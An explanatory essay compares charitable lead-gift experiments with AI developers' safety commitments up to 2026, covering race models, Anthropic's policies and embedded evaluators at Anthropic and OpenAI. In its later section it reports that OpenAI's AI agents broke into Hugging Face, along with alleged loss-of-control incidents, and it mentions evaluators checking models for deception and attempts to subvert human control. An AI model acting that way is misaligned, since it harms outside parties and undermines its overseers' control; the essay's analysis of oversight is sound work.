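Random leaders had as much influence as authorities when both had high scores, but less when both had low scores, judging by how close followers' gifts were to the leader's. So the traits seem to matter, and being an authority may add influence for people who lack them. The score combines all six traits, so we cannot tell from it whether followers cared about a leader's wealth.

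### How much seed money?

In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested different amounts of seed money in a fundraising campaign at the University of Central Florida. In late 1999, the university wrote to 3,000 households with incomes above $70,000 that had given to charity before. It split them into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer for a new environmental research centre.

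The university told each group that it already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the money. It promised half of the groups a refund if they did not raise the rest. If the other groups fell short, it would spend their donations on the centre's other costs.

| Seed money | Still needed | Share who gave | Average gift | Raised without refund offer | Raised with refund offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $2,700 | 3.7% | $15 | $202 | $379 |
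| $1,000 | $2,000 | 6.4% | $26 | $805 | $863 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | 8.2% | $40 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

More seed money brought in more givers and larger gifts, as we would expect from Andreoni's theory. In that theory, seed money brings a project's funding threshold within reach, so people no longer hold back for fear that the project will fail.

The details fit the theory less well. In the theory, donors can predict what others will give, so the total should jump from nothing to enough for the computer. But the total rose gradually, and donors in four of the groups gave even though their groups fell far short. List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that donors may have been unsure what others would give.

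Seed money had much the same effect with refunds as without them, which is a bigger problem for the theory. Donors who will get their money back if the campaign fails have little reason to fear giving to a failed project, so refunds should make seed money unnecessary.

List and Lucking-Reiley consider evidence of quality a promising alternative explanation. The university was the "leader", and it may have shown its commitment to the new centre by putting in more of its own money. Donors may also have taken the seed money as a guide to how much they should give. But a large sum could equally have suggested that they needed to give less, because it left less to raise. Reciprocity seems a less likely explanation, since the university was paying for its own computer, which did little for the public.

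The experiment had no group without seed money, so it measures the effect of a larger early gift compared with a smaller one. Raising the seed money from $300 to $2,000 brought in about $1,340 more per computer, which is less than the extra $1,700 of seed money. A charity should therefore welcome a large early gift from someone else, but if it had provided the extra seed money itself, the added donations would not have covered the cost. List and Lucking-Reiley also expect donations to fall eventually if the seed money comes close to covering the whole cost of a computer.

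### Announcing a gift or using it as a match

A charity with a large early gift can announce that it has the money, or offer to use it to match other people's gifts. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, compared these approaches in a mailing by the Bavarian State Opera in Munich. In June 2006, the opera asked recent ticket buyers to support music workshops for disadvantaged children. Each version of the letter went to about 3,750 people. The amounts below exclude any matching money, and the last column divides total gifts by the number of letters sent.

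| What the opera told people | Share who gave | Average gift | Given per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a lead donor | 3.7% | €74 | €2.79 |
| A donor is giving €60,000 | 3.5% | €132 | €4.62 |
| A donor will add 50 cents to each euro, up to €60,000 | 4.2% | €101 | €4.21 |
| A donor will add a euro to each euro, up to €60,000 | 4.2% | €92 | €3.85 |

Announcing the €60,000 gift raised the average gift by more than three quarters but did not bring in more givers. The median gift also doubled, from €50 to €100, so the increase did not depend on a few very large gifts.

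A threshold is an unlikely explanation. The opera told people that €60,000 would not fully fund the project, but it set no target, and every extra gift could pay for more workshops. Reciprocity doesn't fit well either, because the lead donor was anonymous and had helped children most ticket buyers would never meet.

The gift may have persuaded people that the project was good, as in Vesterlund's theory, though it is then a little surprising that it persuaded nobody new to give. Huck and Rasul suggest that people who already liked the project liked it even more when they learned that somebody else was strongly committed to it. Or mentioning €60,000 may have made a gift of €100 seem more normal.

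Matching displaced some of what donors would otherwise have given. Donors gave €92 on average with the one-for-one match, compared with €132 without the match. The project received €185 per gift once the lead donor's money was included, so donors could give less while the project received more.

If the opera could keep the €60,000 whatever happened, it did best to announce the gift without offering to match other donations. If the lead donor would give the money only as a match, accepting this condition was better than losing the gift.

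*Comparing Charitable Fundraising Schemes* (Huck, Rasul and Shephard, 2015) describes a less common offer in the same mailing, in which the lead donor would add €20 to any gift, however small. Donors cut their own gifts by more than the €20 he added. Huck and colleagues also used the results to simulate other matching schemes that a charity might realistically use, and none raised more from donors than simply announcing the lead gift.

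The Munich experiment helps explain why matching can look more effective than it is. Another field experiment, by Karlan and List (2007), compared matching offers with letters that mentioned no lead donor. Huck and Rasul made the same comparison with the Munich data and found a similar response to matching. But this comparison combines the effects of the match and of learning that a lead donor exists. In Munich, the lead gift raised donations and matching then lowered them, so a charity that tested only matched gifts might wrongly credit the match for the increase.

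Huck and colleagues note that a 2008 study by Rondeau and List also found lead gifts more effective than matching. But this may not be true for poorer donors. In *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck describes an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan in which matching raised total giving by 37%. He attributes the difference to poor donors being much more sensitive to the price of giving.

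### Does the size of the lead gift matter?

A year after the first mailing, the opera wrote to about 2,000 people who had not received it. This time the lead gift was €12,000. Half the letters described the donor as anonymous, and the other half said the donor belonged to the opera's highest circle of patrons.

With the smaller lead gift, 1.5% of people gave when the donor was anonymous and 1.3% when the opera identified the donor. The year before, 3.5% gave when the lead gift was €60,000. Huck and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that a larger lead gift is a stronger sign of quality. The comparison is weak because the letters went out in different years and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two amounts.

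However, Huck and colleagues report that in the experiment Karlan and List published in 2007, the stated size of the matching fund, which ranged from $25,000 to $100,000, made little difference to giving. The Florida experiment randomly varied the size of the early gift and found a large effect, but a larger gift also left less money to raise.

The second opera mailing also provides little evidence on whether identifying the donor helps. It produced only about 15 gifts in one group and 13 in the other, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

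### Naming the Gates Foundation

The donor's name did matter in an experiment with TechnoServe, a charity that works to reduce poverty. In *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, Karlan and List (2012) found that a two-for-one matching offer raised more when it named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation than when the donor was anonymous. Both groups knew that a donor would match their gifts, so neither the match nor the existence of a lead donor can explain the difference.

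Karlan and List report that the foundation's name had the strongest effect on people who had already given to other poverty charities it supported. These people may have been more likely to trust the foundation's judgment. In a 2014 draft, Karlan and List also report that the effect continued after the foundation stopped matching gifts.

Karlan and List argue that the foundation's name worked as evidence that TechnoServe was a good charity, but they do not rule out other explanations. For example, some donors may have liked the idea of giving alongside a famous foundation, regardless of what they thought it knew about TechnoServe.

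This explanation would also account for the different result in Munich, if we take that result at face value. Belonging to a circle of opera patrons shows that someone is generous to the opera, but not that they are good at judging children's workshops. The ticket buyers also already knew the opera, while many of the people TechnoServe contacted may have known little about the organization.

A second experiment compared the Gates match with a letter that mentioned no match. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that studies anti-poverty programmes, the share of people who gave rose by 80% with the match, from 0.5% to about 0.9%. They were also more likely to give again, but the average gift did not change.

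### More givers or larger gifts

The Gates offer therefore brought in more givers without raising the average gift, while the announcement in Munich raised the average gift without bringing in more givers. In Florida, more seed money increased both. The Gates and Munich results may differ because a lead gift persuades strangers that a charity deserves a donation, but persuades existing supporters that it deserves a larger one. The ticket buyers in Munich had a connection to the opera, and even without a lead gift they were about seven times as likely to give as the people TechnoServe contacted.

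The donor's wealth may matter too. *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers* (Levin, Levitt and List) studied more than 5,000 rich donors to a university. Signs that a programme was good affected how much these donors gave, but not whether they gave. The price of giving mattered little to them, which fits Huck's view that matching works better with poor donors. But these donors were followers, so the study doesn't show whether others would copy them.

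The experiments in Bolivia, Florida and Munich didn't test the same gift from a rich and a poor leader, and neither did the comparison of the Gates Foundation with an anonymous donor. The Gates Foundation is rich, but it is also famous and experienced at choosing charities. The evidence supports the idea that people follow a leader who seems to know something, but it doesn't show that they follow a leader for being rich.

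### How little the followers had to lose

Most followers in these experiments gave very little relative to their means. The median gift in Bolivia was 5 bolivianos, a ninth of what people earned at the meeting. In Florida, even the groups with the most seed money gave an average of $40 from household incomes above $70,000. Recipients of the Munich letters had spent an average of more than €400 on opera tickets in the previous year, and most gave nothing.

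The followers were not competing with the leader either. When a ticket buyer gives €100, the donor who gave €60,000 gains no advantage over her, even if she gives more than he expected. She only has to decide whether the workshops are worth the money. If giving also helped a rival overtake her, she might keep her money even if the leader's gift had convinced her that the cause was good.

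## Do early AI safety commitments raise or replace others' efforts?

Companies that develop advanced AI compete, so a developer that copies a rival's costly safety measure may fall behind one that doesn't. Several have nonetheless announced measures similar to those of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In autumn 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised to match one of Anthropic's commitments and then arranged something narrower. It is unclear how much Anthropic's example influenced these decisions, because OpenAI was also under pressure from governments and from its own accidents. There is no good evidence that any developer did less because another had done more.

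### Who benefits from a safety measure?

Published safety research is close to a pure public good. If one developer publishes a way to detect when a model is lying, its rivals can use the method for free, so they have less reason to work on the problem themselves, as in Varian's model. But a good method might also make other research more productive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that developers do safety research together to avoid a race to the bottom.

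Sharing tests probably replaces less of what others do, because one developer's tests leave plenty for the others to do. After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's view that such tests work better when organizations compare notes, since no single team can think of every useful scenario.

A developer's efforts to prevent accidents also benefit its rivals, but they can give those rivals a reason to do more themselves. Suppose two developers each have a business worth 100 if neither causes a disaster, and nothing if either does. A careless developer has a 40% chance of causing one and a careful developer has a 10% chance. Being careful costs 20.

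In this example, two developers each value avoiding disaster at 100, and being careful costs 20. If its rival is careless, a developer that is careful raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 36% to 54%, which is worth 18. If its rival is careful, the chance rises from 54% to 81%, which is worth 27. Each developer therefore wants to be careful only if the other is. If one visibly commits to being careful before its rival decides, the rival will be careful too, and the first developer ends up with 61, compared with 36 if both are careless.

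This result changes if a careless developer can also win customers from a careful one. The follower stays careless if the extra customers are worth more than 7 to it. The leader then ends up with less than 34 and would have done better to be careless too.

A developer falls behind most directly when it delays a model or pauses its training. Rivals are safer while it waits, but they can also overtake it. They might relax because they have less competition, or speed up to take the lead.

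Letting in outside evaluators takes staff time and may expose trade secrets or embarrassing mistakes. It may also earn a developer the trust of customers and politicians, which makes rivals that refuse look worse. Those rivals then have a reason to do the same, or at least the parts that outsiders can see.

### What models of AI races predict

Varian's model seems to have no close equivalent in which developers choose their safety effort one after another. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023), a regulator moves first and the companies follow. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race in which companies choose at the same time. In each round of its two-player version, a company earns 1.4 points more and advances faster by choosing the unsafe option, whatever its rival does. The harm comes later, as a growing risk to the company itself. As in the linear game, one player's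 good example doesn't change which option earns the other more in that round.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a closer case, in which one of three developers commits to slowing down and the others respond. Each developer divides its computing power between making its models more capable, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%, so the developers choose only how fast to go. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a large prize, and those that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

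When the developers compete freely, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a strength of competition that produces the 50%. These numbers are assumptions, so the results below illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

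If a rule held all three developers to the pace that is jointly best for them, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. If only one of them kept to that pace, the other two would cut their capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance would be 57%. Gan's formula implies that the chance would have been about 61% if the other two had not responded. The leader's own restraint therefore lowers the risk by 14 percentage points, and its effect on the others lowers it by only about 4 more.

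The others slow down because the leader has almost dropped out of the race, which gives each of them a better chance of winning the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. But they might speed up if the prize were smaller. When one of three developers slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving developer has without winning it. The leader would also gain by breaking its pledge, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds everybody.

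Better safety research can make developers less cautious. If it became 25% more productive at all three developers, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if they kept the same speed. But speed would then be less dangerous, so they would raise capability research to 61% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would be 66%. They would lose about a quarter of the improvement. A developer that gives away a good safety method might therefore lead its rivals to race faster, even if they do as much safety research as before.

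Sharing capability research would have the opposite effect in this model. If every developer published every advance immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace that is best for the group. In practice, companies would be tempted to publish late or withhold some research, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. Both companies race if the danger is low enough and hold back if it is high enough. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

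When the companies in this model hold back, the one in front may pause while the one behind races to catch up. So a rival that keeps going has not necessarily rejected the leader's example, because it may slow down once it catches up. Holding back is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, since one could build a lead before the other noticed. Outside evaluators might help, but only if their reports told rivals enough about a company's progress.

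### Safety policies since 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and to hold back a risky model until it had strong enough safeguards. Other leading developers later published their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic called its policy the first of its kind and welcomed commitments by more than 16 companies to follow safety plans. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an updated review of what these policies had in common.

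Anyone could read the 2023 policy, but Anthropic gave up little by publishing it. The company would have to make large sacrifices only if a model turned out to be dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Rivals also couldn't infer much from the policy, since a developer could write one whether or not it had found anything alarming. Anthropic gave better evidence in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons.

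The policy was also easy to change. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it reached the third. Claude Opus 4 was its first model with third-level protections, but Obsolete reported that the policy then in force lacked the detailed warning-sign tests promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024, and that it published its past versions with descriptions of major changes.

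Other developers may have written safety policies because Anthropic did, but governments were also interested, and the companies made their commitments ahead of an international summit. Some of the safety work began before Anthropic's policy. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out six months before the policy. Anthropic's example may have done more to spread the practice of writing safety plans down than to spread the work itself.

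### The promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

Keeping the original promise could have put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage, since rivals might have overtaken it during a pause. But a first mover influences others only if they believe its commitment will last, and Anthropic was able to withdraw this one by rewriting its own policy. Gan's model would lead us to expect this change from a developer that has promised to slow down alone. We can't infer from the change whether rivals had planned to take advantage of a pause or to join it.

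Anthropic did not retreat on everything. That month it also issued a report on the risks of its models, and METR (2026) reviewed its section on AI that automates research. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models in those months. The four companies took part in the same exercise, so we can't treat one as the leader and the others as followers. They seem to have been more willing to accept outside review than to slow down.

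A developer that doesn't trust its rivals to follow its example can ask the government to require them to. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by outside experts and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, The Decoder reports. Mandatory tests would reduce a careful developer's competitive disadvantage, because its rivals would have to pass them too.

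### New promises in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace at which AI models improve. As a first step, he promised to bring in "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported slowing the pace.

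Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This is a disagreement about whether every company needs to slow down. It would be crowding out only if Meta had become less careful because Anthropic had promised to be more careful.

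On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. Gan describes four parts: internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Meta could therefore sign it without accepting Amodei's call to slow down.

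In Gan's model, the accord can reduce risk only by improving safety work. Even if it led all three developers to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, using computing power that had served customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

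### What Anthropic and OpenAI carried out

Anthropic moved first again. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

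OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside organizations. METR would look for bad behaviour in a large training run, and Goodfire would study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to subvert human control.

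Apollo's team at OpenAI is the same size as METR's at Anthropic but works under more restrictive terms. The table's information on Anthropic comes from Reuters and Clubic. Its information on OpenAI comes from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

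| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on site | Six | Six |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Whom they can talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
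| What they can publish | Their findings, with narrow redactions but no veto | Two reports, with redactions; they need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence for anything staff tell them |

This comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Reuters reports that both companies earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

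OpenAI still did less than Altman had promised. One critic told NPR that none of the four organizations assessing OpenAI could read its internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access.

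By the start of December 2026, METR's team had been at Anthropic for about six weeks. OpenAI had signed its agreements, but even if work began on the day of each announcement, Transluce would not finish until late December and Apollo until March 2027. It was too early to compare the evaluators' findings or to tell whether either company had changed anything as a result.

Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators was more convincing than its 2023 policy. The commitment exposes the company to leaks and to public criticism that it cannot veto, and outsiders can see whether METR publishes anything. Anthropic could probably still end the arrangement if it became inconvenient, but people would notice. The $1 billion is weaker evidence of sacrifice because it is only an expected amount over five years, and because Accenture may hope to sell similar services to other developers.

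### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic's example?

The best evidence that Amodei's pledge raised others' efforts is Altman's pledge, which came on the same day and promised the same kind of access. Refusing would have been awkward for Altman once a close rival had agreed. But this pressure applied mostly to the promise, which everyone could see, and was weaker when OpenAI later settled who could talk to whom.

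OpenAI also had its own reasons. In July 2026, its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on site for a total of six days. Anthropic had not yet made its pledge. After such an incident, OpenAI hardly needed Anthropic to show it that outside checks were worthwhile, so Hermalin's theory, in which followers learn something new from the leader's sacrifice, explains little here.

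Government pressure may also have mattered. OpenAI said the new assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's pledge. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI around the time of the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But the lawsuit can't explain the whole plan, because OpenAI was already negotiating with outside reviewers by mid-October.

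Public relations could explain why both companies chose this measure. Reuters describes AI companies as presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. Letting in evaluators may reassure the public while requiring a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. More than 1,300 computer scientists also pressed for action by signing an open letter in favour of slowing AI development. But they addressed it to the US government, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's own staff demanded.

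The accord may have weakened Anthropic's example by giving OpenAI an easier standard to meet. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the accord, although it falls short of Altman's promise. Followers in Yu and Kocher's experiment similarly favoured whichever idea of a fair contribution let them give less. But without the accord, OpenAI might have offered the same limited access, or none.

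The same problem arises with the other signatories. If Google, Meta or xAI did less than OpenAI after September, this would not by itself show that Anthropic's efforts had replaced theirs. To show crowding out, we would need evidence that one of them dropped safety work because Anthropic was doing it.
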